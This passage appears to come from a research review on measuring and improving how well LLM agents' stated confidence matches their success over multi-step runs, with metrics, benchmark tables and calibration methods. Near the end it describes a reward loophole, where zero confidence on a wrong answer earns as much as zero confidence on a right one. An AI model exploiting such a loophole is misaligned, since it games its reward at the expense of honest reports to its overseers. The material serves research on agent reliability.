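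Duan and colleagues tested the method on five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. On tasks that required operating a Linux computer, its average AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best average of ordinary step uncertainties. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. These gains over simple averaging were modest for a method that needs so many samples. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the model, so that part contains information about failure.

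Entropy also differs from the risk of failure. Lin and colleagues explain that an agent may be uncertain between several actions that would all work, or certain of one that won't. For example, an agent choosing between the searches "Marie Curie birthplace" and "where was Marie Curie born" has some entropy, even though either search would work.

Duan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested how well their scores separate correct results from incorrect ones, but they did not measure calibration. Neither score is a probability, so a SAUP score of 0.47 does not mean that 47% of such runs fail. Getting a probability requires fitting a recalibration map to runs with known final outcomes. Any resulting calibration comes from those outcomes, which could also be used to recalibrate a simpler score. One such score comes from showing the model the transcript of its run and asking whether the run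 succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan found this to be the strongest inexpensive method in most of their tests, and it needs no rule for combining steps.

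## Measuring calibration at successive points in a run

If an agent states after every step how likely its run is to succeed, a run of fifty steps produces fifty forecasts but only one outcome. ECE needs one confidence value for each outcome, so *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces each run to its last, average or lowest confidence and computes ECE across runs. The paper calls this measure Trajectory-ECE.

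The last confidence value in a run usually comes too late to change how the run goes. Taking the average or minimum of a run's values can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs. In every run, it first states a confidence of 0.5, then states 1 or 0 once the outcome is certain. All of these forecasts are calibrated, but their average is 0.75 in every successful run and 0.25 in every failed one, which gives an ECE of 0.25.

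### One pool for all checkpoints

Lin and colleagues keep every forecast instead. They pair the estimate at each checkpoint with the final outcome of its run, put the pairs from all runs into one pool, and compute binned ECE as usual. They call the result trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE:

$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|I_m|}{n}\,\left|\frac{1}{|I_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in I_m} Y^{(j)} - \frac{1}{|I_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in I_m}\hat{R}\big(h_t^{(j)}\big)\right|$$

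Here *I*ₘ is the set of checkpoints whose estimate falls into bin *m*, *n* is the number of checkpoints in all runs, and *Y*⁽ʲ⁾ is the outcome of run *j*. The estimate *R̂* can come from any source, including a trained model such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026). The evaluator has to choose the checkpoints by a rule that does not depend on the estimates, such as taking every step. If low confidence stops a run, the estimates determine which checkpoints exist, so Lin and colleagues advise turning off confidence-based stopping during the test or correcting for its effect.

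Pooling confidence statements across checkpoints can hide miscalibration at each one. For example, an agent might work on 100 tasks and state a 0.60 probability of success at each of two checkpoints. Sixty runs end before the second checkpoint, and 56 of them succeed. The other 40 are harder, and only 14 succeed.

| Checkpoint | Runs | Estimate | Successful runs | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
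| First | 100 | 0.60 | 70 | −0.10 |
| Second | 40 | 0.60 | 14 | +0.25 |
| Pooled | 140 | 0.60 | 84 | 0 |

The agent is underconfident at the first checkpoint and overconfident at the second, but TC-ECE is zero because all 140 estimates share a bin, where the two errors cancel. To expose such errors, Lin and colleagues also compute ECE for each step and report the average and the largest value, here 0.175 and 0.25. The largest value is always at least as high as TC-ECE, but the average can be lower because it weights every step equally, regardless of how many estimates each step has.

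The calibration error also depends on how runs are weighted. TC-ECE counts every checkpoint equally, so each of the 40 longer runs counts twice. If every run has the same total weight, the success rate in the pool is 0.70 and the error is 0.10. Lin and colleagues report both the first version, which describes the average checkpoint, and the second, which describes the average run.

### Three hundred questions, step by step

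They tried the measure on 300 HotpotQA questions with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The agent could search for an article or give its answer, and had at most six steps. At each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct, which produced 954 checkpoints. It answered 65.7 percent of the questions correctly, counting the 12 runs that never reached an answer as failures. TC-ECE with ten equal-width bins was 0.125.

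| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean estimate | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Signed gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

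Up to step 3, the success rate hardly changed while the agent's estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.84. After that the estimate fell, but the success rate fell further, because most of the runs that were going well had ended. An agent still searching at step 6 was unlikely to succeed, and its estimate of 0.45 was too high. The average gap between the estimate and the success rate was −0.096 over steps 1 and 2 and +0.286 over steps 4 to 6, a difference of 0.381 (95 percent interval 0.248 to 0.505).

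The signed gap averaged over all 954 checkpoints is only about +0.01, because the low early estimates and the high later ones nearly cancel. Pooled TC-ECE is 0.125, close to the 0.133 obtained by averaging the absolute gaps in the table, weighted by the number of checkpoints. This is presumably because the low and high estimates mostly fell into different bins. In this test, the pooled score roughly reflects the size of the average error at each step but does not show that the errors changed direction.

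Recalibrating on pooled checkpoints can leave large errors at individual steps. Lin and colleagues fitted the pooled checkpoints with isotonic regression, which can produce any map that never decreases as confidence rises. This cut TC-ECE to 0.028, but the largest error at a single step was still 0.260, and the signed gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew. A single map cannot raise an estimate of 0.6 at step 1 and lower the same estimate at step 5.

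### How much chance adds to the worst step

For the agent's stated estimates, the largest ECE at any step was 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled value. This difference may not mean that calibration depends on the step, because binned estimates of ECE tend to be too high when groups are small. Step 4 has only 55 checkpoints to spread over its bins. Taking the maximum also tends to select a step where chance has inflated the ECE.

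Lin and colleagues estimated how large the ratio would be by chance by simulating a predictor that is calibrated at every step, with the same numbers of checkpoints and the same bins. In 20,000 simulations, the median ratio was 2.20, and 95 percent of the ratios lay between 1.13 and 5.02. The observed ratio of 2.3 is therefore about what chance would produce. Of the five estimators they compared, only the recalibrated one had a ratio above this range, at 9.3.

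The null explains the ratio, but the drift in the signed gaps is far too large to be chance. The ratio misses this drift partly because it ignores the direction of the gaps and leaves out the steps where they are largest. The researchers computed ECE only for steps with at least 30 checkpoints, and step 5 had 29. Researchers can still report the signed gap for steps with fewer checkpoints, along with the number of checkpoints.

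All checkpoints in a run share one outcome, so the researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling whole runs. The interval for the TC-ECE of the stated estimates is 0.102 to 0.165. Resampling single checkpoints would have made it only a little narrower, since these runs averaged 3.2 steps, but the difference grows with the length of the runs. Refitting the recalibration map in every resample, instead of fitting it once, had a larger effect here, raising the upper end of the map's interval from 0.076 to 0.133. Hathidara resamples whole tasks in live tests, but not in offline ones, for the same reason the researchers resampled whole runs.

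### A baseline that only counts steps

A logistic regression that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far is a simple baseline for the agent's own estimate. It uses no information about the question or the pages the agent has read.

| Estimate | TC-ECE | TC-ECE, runs weighted equally | Largest ECE at one step | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.125 | 0.147 | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
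| Stated, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.260 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.167 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Steps so far | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Steps so far and final run length | 0.097 | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

The step count scored 0.046, much better than the agent, although its estimates barely varied and its AUROC was low. The agent's estimates ranked outcomes slightly better but were less accurate as probabilities. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons, so 300 questions were too few to show which forecast was better.

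In the last row of the table, adding the run's final length to the baseline improved both the Brier score and AUROC, but that length is not yet known at step 2. In this test, 77.1 percent of the three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13.3 percent of those that reached the six-step limit, many of which never produced an answer. The final length therefore reveals much of the outcome, and an estimate that uses only the information available at the time would look weak by comparison.

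A run's final length also affects the result when researchers plot calibration against the fraction of the run completed. The first step of a three-step run is a third of the way through, so the opening quarter contains only steps from the 55 runs that lasted at least four steps. Those runs succeeded 34.5 percent of the time. The agent looks overconfident in the opening quarter and underconfident at step 1 because the two measurements cover different sets of runs.

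### The same questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro

Qwen2.5-32B is an older model, so Lin and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model. It answered 71.7 percent of the questions correctly, in 2.7 steps on average, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5-32B. It was overconfident at every step. The signed gap was +0.245 early in the runs and +0.608 late, although the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints.

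The runs were so short and similar that the step count ranked outcomes no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). The model's stated estimates ranked them better, and the difference remained significant after correction, but their TC-ECE was more than 0.2 higher than the baseline's. The stronger model gave more right answers but worse-calibrated probabilities on the same questions. This is some evidence, from one model on one short task, that the overconfidence isn't confined to older open models.

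### Chains of unrelated questions

The product of step confidences in the table above is a naive estimate with the two sources of error described in the previous section: overconfidence at individual steps and dependence between steps. To measure each, the researchers needed a correct label for every step. They gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions from either GSM8K (school mathematics) or TriviaQA (trivia), and counted a chain as successful if all four answers were right. The model answered each chain either in one shared context or with a fresh context for every question. There were 150 chains for each of the four combinations of question set and context.

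The model was right on 73 to 79 percent of the questions and stated confidences between 0.90 and 0.98. Its ECE for single answers was 0.16 to 0.20. For whole chains, the product of its confidences had an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53. A logistic regression on simple summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean and minimum, lowered the whole-chain ECE to between 0.04 and 0.18 without modelling any dependence.

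Errors were clearly correlated in only one condition, mathematics problems in a shared context, where the correlation was 0.089, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.159. The average product of the stated confidences was 0.840, the product of the actual accuracies was 0.372, and the chains succeeded 42.0 percent of the time. Overconfidence at individual steps therefore added 0.468 to the estimated chance of success, and dependence between errors narrowed the gap between estimated and actual success by 0.048. No question uses the answer to another, which makes strong dependence unlikely, so the small correlation is weak evidence about agents whose later steps build on earlier ones.

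### Household tasks of up to 50 steps

ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, is closer to real agent work because each action changes what the agent can do next. Its planner can compute how many actions remain to the goal, so the researchers could label every step. They ran Qwen3.5-9B 512 times and Llama-3.1-8B (2024) 416 times on the same 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps per run. For ALFWorld, "early" and "late" in the table mean the first ten and last ten of those 50 steps.

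| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early signed gap | Late signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.657 | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.717 | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.514 | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.317 | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four were overconfident late in their runs, and more so than early on, when some models were overconfident and others underconfident. On ALFWorld, the agents also stated their confidence in each action, and those values were too low throughout, with the gap widening from −0.225 to −0.311 for Qwen and from −0.107 to −0.133 for Llama. At the same late step, an agent could be underconfident about its action and far overconfident about its run, so a correction fitted to one kind of confidence would make the other worse.

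The step-count baseline beat the stated estimates on every measure here, with a TC-ECE of 0.021 for Qwen's runs and 0.009 for Llama's. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the stated estimates. But these AUROC figures compare checkpoints from different steps, and the baseline scores high because failing runs continue to the limit, which fills the late steps with failures. At any given step it gives every run the same number, so it can't help someone decide which of two agents at step 20 needs checking.

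The same effect may explain part of Llama's pooled AUROC of 0.293, because its average estimate rose from about 0.6 at most in the first ten steps to at least 0.83 in the last ten. That rise alone pushes a pooled AUROC below 0.5, so the figure may not support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that a monitor relying on this signal would do worse than one that ignored it. Computing AUROC separately at each step would show whether the estimates also ranked runs wrongly at the same step.

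Recalibrating Llama's estimates produced a TC-ECE below 0.001, the best in the study, but an AUROC of 0.498. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, so it flattened the estimates to about 0.11 everywhere, which was the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. Of the runs themselves, 31.7 percent succeeded. The two shares imply that successful runs averaged about 13 steps, while failed runs used nearly all 50 and so counted almost four times as heavily. At step 1, where every run is still present, an estimate of 0.11 is about 0.2 too low, and the near-zero TC-ECE doesn't reflect this error.

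The step labels also let the researchers measure dependence. For each step they computed the correlation between that step succeeding and all earlier steps having succeeded, comparing repeated runs of the same game so that differences in difficulty would not count. The result depended heavily on what made a step correct:

| A step is correct if it... | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not move away from the goal | +0.035 | +0.021 |
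| is an action the environment allows | +0.178 | +0.267 |
| moves closer to the goal | +0.395 | +0.265 |

Under the most lenient label, nearly every step is correct, so there is little variation to correlate, and the interval for Llama includes zero. Even so, the weak dependence adds up over a long run. For Qwen, multiplying the steps' success rates predicts that 49.0 percent of runs will reach step 20 without an error, but 62.2 percent did. Over 50 steps, the prediction is 13.9 percent and the actual figure is 27.4 percent. The bound from the previous section limits the prediction's error to 0.233 at step 20, where the actual error was 0.132, but at step 50 the bound is 0.757, which is too loose to be of much use.

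First errors came early, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and at that step both models stated an average confidence above 0.84 in the action they were taking. In about six out of ten runs with an error, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Only 10 percent of Qwen's runs with an error and 8 percent of Llama's succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent recovering from the error. Harder games may also cause both more errors and more failures, so the figures don't show how many runs an early warning would have saved.

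### Evidence from other studies

Confidence estimates made late in a run can be overconfident and still distinguish successful runs from failed ones better than early estimates do. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on research questions that took up to 80 tool calls. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at 90 percent, and 0.85 at the end. Compared with its average over the first 70 percent of a run, the final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones. One likely reason early estimates are less informative is that they were often based on a line of search the agent later abandoned. On one benchmark, agents switched to a different line of search at least once in 87 percent of runs.

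Li and colleagues measure progress as a fraction of the run, so every run contributes to every point and the success rate stays the same throughout. Lin and colleagues report results by step number. As successful runs drop out, the success rate among the remaining runs falls, which widens the signed gap unless the agent lowers its estimate to match. The falling success rate can't explain all of the late overconfidence, because the HotpotQA agent was also overconfident in the last quarter of its runs.

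ECE can also rise with step number in written reasoning without tools. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compared token-based confidence with the final answer and found an ECE of 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth. Because ECE uses absolute differences, these scores don't show whether the model became overconfident or underconfident.

Pooling can conceal differences between agents as well as between steps. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a system that predicts from the start of a run how it will end. Its predictions of success were too confident by 0.019 on average across ten models, but by 0.186 for runs by gpt-5-mini.

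### Criticism and an alternative

Lin and colleagues offer TC-ECE as a starting point, not a standard. As of early October 2026, no other group appears to have published results with it. The most relevant criticism predates TC-ECE and concerns Trajectory-ECE. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) object that Trajectory-ECE ignores resolution. A perfect score stays perfect if every estimate is replaced with the average for its bin, even though this removes whatever distinguished the runs within that bin. They also object to reducing a run to one number. TC-ECE does not do that, but it too ignores resolution, as the flattened Llama estimates show.

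Their alternative scores the forecast at every step with a rule that rewards honest probabilities, and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y)$$

*F*ₜ is the forecast at step *t*, *S* is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, and the weights *w*ₜ are positive and fixed in advance. Raghu and colleagues prove that an agent gets the best expected score only by giving its true probability of success at every step. With the Brier score and equal weights, the weighted score is essentially the average Brier score over checkpoints, which Lin and colleagues recommend reporting next to TC-ECE. The two proposals differ mainly in which number is primary. An uninformative forecast can't get a perfect proper score, but the score alone doesn't show whether or when an agent was overconfident.

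Raghu and colleagues tested their score on 201 customer-support runs by Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 open model that nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90 or more. Recalibration changed AUROC by only 0.01 but improved a logarithmic version of their score by 5.67. On that version, the original estimates did far worse than always stating the base rate, and the recalibrated ones did 0.008 better. Most of the improvement came from avoiding the logarithmic score's severe penalty for confident mistakes. The recalibrated estimates still contained hardly any information about which runs would succeed.

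They also highlight runs that a step limit cuts off. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 145 of 308 usable runs ended this way, after 30 steps on average compared with about 10 for completed runs. The agent's confidence was almost the same in both groups, so leaving out the unfinished runs would discard many of the cases where a warning mattered most. Lin and colleagues count runs that reach the limit without an answer as failures, which is right if success means finishing within the limit. If the user could allow more steps, the run's outcome is unknown, and scoring its forecasts requires estimating how often the agent would have succeeded from where it stopped.

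## How well calibrated agents have been found to be

A user can ask for an agent's chance of success before a run, to decide whether to start it, or afterwards, to decide whether to accept the result. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were frontier models at the time. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes to several files. A run succeeded if its proposed code change passed the benchmark's tests.

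### Coding agents that predict their own success

A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success. It could read files but not run code. Before the run it saw only the task and the codebase, and afterwards it also saw the patch. In one version of the later review, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model (success rate) | Estimate made | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
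|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (0.35) | before the run | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | after the run | +0.39 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | after, looking for bugs | +0.26 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (0.22) | before the run | +0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | after the run | +0.55 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | after, looking for bugs | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (0.27) | before the run | +0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
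| | after the run | +0.34 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | after, looking for bugs | +0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

All three models were overconfident at every point in the table. Before the run, Gemini's average estimate was 99 percent. ECE and the signed gap were almost equal at that stage, so the estimates were too high at nearly every confidence level and the choice of bins hardly matters. A forecaster who always stated the model's success rate would have had a better Brier score than the agents: 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. A user with a record of earlier tasks could therefore have made better forecasts than the agents did.

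Seeing the patch did not help the models tell good patches from bad ones. AUROC was lower after the run than before it for all three, although the intervals are wide and no single difference is significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One patch that failed had added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another function would still leave the field out of the output, and gave it 25 percent.

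Looking for bugs lowered ECE for every model, but at about twice the cost per task. For GPT, it lowered confidence by almost the same amount on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12), so it corrected the overall level of confidence without helping to tell good patches from bad. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews corrected the level better, with an ECE of 0.01. Chance alone would produce a larger error on 100 new tasks, so the ECE is probably that low because the scaling was fitted to the same tasks it was tested on. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, but the difference was not significant.

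The models became less confident during their runs. Claude's average estimate fell from 0.58 a quarter of the way through to 0.17 three quarters of the way through, below its success rate of 0.27. But it fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop did little to show which runs would fail. When Claude later reviewed the finished patches, its average estimate was 0.61. As a reviewer, it saw a patch instead of the record of an unfinished run, and it answered a different prompt, so a model's calibration at one point is weak evidence of its calibration at another.

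In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's, so a preference for their own work does not explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT succeeded more often, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better.

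*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on each of five agent benchmarks. Its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across three methods of obtaining confidence. These figures, like those for the coding agents, describe multi-step runs rather than single answers. Averaged over five models, the success rate was slightly lower with more elaborate methods, falling from 28.6 percent with the simplest to 27.0 percent with the most elaborate.

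### Where the confidence comes from

Some of this overconfidence may come from how researchers estimate confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan compared several confidence estimates on the same runs. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, and gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The agents attempted 200 exercises in calling software functions and 278 simulated customer-service requests to a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Each run had a single benchmark label for success or failure.

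One source of confidence estimates was the average probability of the tokens in the agent's actions. Its ECE ranged from 0.15 to 0.89 across the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In every combination, the success rate and ECE add up to between 0.85 and 0.98, as one would expect if confidence was always close to 1, because ECE then roughly equals the failure rate. The ECE of 0.89 came from gpt-oss-20b on the function-calling tasks, where it succeeded 5 percent of the time, so that figure almost entirely reflects how hard the tasks were for that model.

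Another source of confidence was P(True), applied to the record of the run up to the agent's last action. The ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.56, and some of the error was underconfidence. MiniMax-M3 succeeded on 74 percent of the airline tasks, with an ECE of 0.56. Overconfidence can contribute at most the failure rate, 0.26, because confidence can't exceed 1, so at least 0.30 of the error came from underconfidence. The same calculation shows substantial underconfidence for MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks. Agents can therefore be underconfident when they judge their own record, even though stated forecasts in the coding study were too high.

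The remaining source of confidence was agreement with three further runs of the same task. In one version, a separate model judged whether each further run had reached the same outcome as the original. The ECE of this score ranged from 0.07 to 0.43. Its AUROC was 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, compared with 0.36 for P(True). But it was only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecom tasks, because the agent failed 89 percent of the time and its failures were often consistent. Across the three customer-service domains, the judge found the same outcome in 95 percent of pairs where both runs succeeded, but also in 40 percent of pairs where both failed.

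| Source of confidence | Extra agent runs | Average of the best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own run | none | 0.69 |
| Agreement of final messages | 3 | 0.60 |
| Agreement of actions | 3 | 0.71 |
| Agreement of outcomes, according to a judge | 3 | 0.69 |

These averages use the best score of each kind for each combination of model and dataset, chosen after the results were known, which favours the kinds with many variants. The researchers had a dozen ways to compute a score from token probabilities but only two ways to ask the model for a judgement, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.69 is probably larger in practice. Agreement of actions does only slightly better than self-judgement and requires three extra runs. In eight of the 20 combinations, fewer than 20 runs had the rarer outcome, so many individual rankings are uncertain.

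### Search tools and code interpreters

An agent's tools may also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, distinguish evidence tools, such as web search, from verification tools, such as a code interpreter. They expected search results to contain noise that a model mistakes for support, and running code to give definite feedback. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model from 2024, without tools, with tools and only instructions for using them, and after reinforcement learning with the tools. The model stated its confidence in each final answer.

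Their measure was the average confidence on wrong answers, computed on the questions that all three versions got wrong.

| Tool and questions | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy after training | Confidence when wrong, without tool | Confidence when wrong, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 15.5% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.967 |
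| Code, AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code, and the differences between the first and last versions were statistically significant. High confidence would therefore be a less reliable way to rule out errors with the search agent on these questions.

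This does not establish that search made the agent less calibrated overall, because the measure leaves out right answers and the share of answers that are wrong. If *a* is accuracy, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the average confidence in wrong and right answers, then

$$\text{signed gap} = (1-a)\,c_0 - a\,(1-c_1)$$

On Natural Questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was at least 0.845 × 0.879 − 0.155 = 0.59 without search, even if the model had no confidence in its right answers. After training with search, the gap was at most 0.569 × 0.948 = 0.54, even if the model was certain of every right answer. Overconfidence therefore fell, provided that the questions all versions got wrong are typical of each version's wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the gap would have stayed near 0.7 if the model was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

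The result for code also depends on how the model learned to use the tool. On MATH-500, telling the model about the interpreter without further training lowered its confidence in wrong answers to 0.913, but also lowered its accuracy to 48.6 percent. If its confidence in right answers was similar, the signed gap grew from 0.34 to 0.43, whereas after training it was 0.12. The study used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so its results don't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the task. Xuan and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks that found higher calibration errors in search agents than in models without tools. This supports their concern about search but isn't evidence about code.

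### Scoring each step or the whole response

When an agent makes several decisions, an evaluator can score the whole response at once, or score each step and flag the response if any step looks doubtful. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared the two methods on a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The model used a calculator to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K in about five steps each, and answered chains of about 13 questions on texts from CoQA. GPT-5 labelled the steps and the whole responses by comparing the responses with reference solutions.

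| AUROC for finding errors | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the agent | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as evaluator | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Score from token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Evaluator trained on labelled steps or responses | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

Scoring by step improved every method on CoQA but made two of the four much worse on GSM8K. Mavi and colleagues suspect that the calculator's results distort the token probabilities there. The labels may also explain part of the difference between the columns, since finding a wrong answer is a different problem from finding a conversation that contains one. The agent answered 81.2 percent of the CoQA questions correctly, but only 16.1 percent of its conversations were entirely right. If errors were independent,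 a conversation of average length would be entirely right about 6 percent of the time. Errors therefore probably clustered, although differences in conversation length also raise the share that were entirely right.

The best evaluator was a separate copy of the model trained on labelled cases. The agent's own stated confidence stayed close to chance on GSM8K however it was collected. The study is therefore better evidence for training an evaluator than for asking an agent to express doubt more often.

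Scoring each step can also catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which made up 60 of 879 GSM8K cases. In one, the agent invented the ages of two people but still got their combined age right. The trained evaluator caught 60 percent of these cases when it scored each step and 37 percent when it scored the whole response. GPT-4.1-mini caught more by scoring the whole response (50 percent) than by scoring each step (30 percent).

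### Estimating success from the record of a run

Holistic Trajectory Calibration leaves the agent as it is and learns to predict success from the token probabilities of a finished run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, it summarizes them in 48 numbers, called features, of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next;
- how much it fluctuates within a step;
- how high it is at the beginning and end of the run;
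- how the run is structured, for example its number of steps.

A logistic regression gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of success. One version keeps all 48 features, and a reduced version sets the weights of the less useful ones to zero, which helps when there are few labelled runs. In tests with 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the regression had lower average error than larger neural networks, and its results varied less between repetitions.

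The eight benchmarks were SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA for factual questions; MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for mathematics and expert knowledge; and GAIA for tasks that require planning and tools. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each run had succeeded, and its judgments matched those of human experts in 90 to 95 percent of a checked sample.

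| Method | SimpleQA: ECE, AUROC | GPQA: ECE, AUROC | HLE: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probability of the last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduced | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

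The drop in ECE on HLE is the most impressive but probably the least informative, because most of the improvement could have come from learning how rarely the agent succeeded. The last step's token probability was too high by about 0.686 and had a Brier score of 0.561. The square of that gap accounts for 0.471 of the score, and the remaining 0.090 is roughly what variation in the outcomes would contribute if a tenth of the answers were right. At that success rate, always stating a confidence of 0.1 would give a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the new method's 0.090. The new method's AUROC of 0.644 shows that its confidence also partly distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

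Temperature scaling was also at a disadvantage on HLE. When the outcome is either success or failure, it can lower a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it. If only a tenth of the answers were right, its error could not fall below about 0.4. Platt scaling can also shift the curve, so it would have been a fairer comparison. The results on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence for the method, whose AUROC was clearly higher there.

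The paper also reports GAIA results for a calibrator trained on runs from several other datasets. This General Agent Calibrator had the lowest ECE of the methods compared. That is encouraging for developers with few labelled runs because it suggests that some signs of failure carry over to new kinds of task. However, the low ECE could again reflect a suitable average confidence, so the calibrator's AUROC is needed to judge whether it can pick out the failing runs.

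### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train the agent to state better numbers. Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward search agents for both right answers and accurate confidence. The simplest such reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome. This has a loophole, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns zero, the same as a right answer given with zero confidence. Their own reward separates the two cases. If *q* is the stated confidence,

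$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never more than 0. But the reward favours honest confidence only if the two constants are equal. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at

$$q = \frac{\beta_1\,p}{\beta_1\,p + \beta_2\,(1-p)}$$

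which equals *p* when β₁ = β₂. If β₁ were twice β₂, an agent with an even chance of being right would do best to state 0.67.

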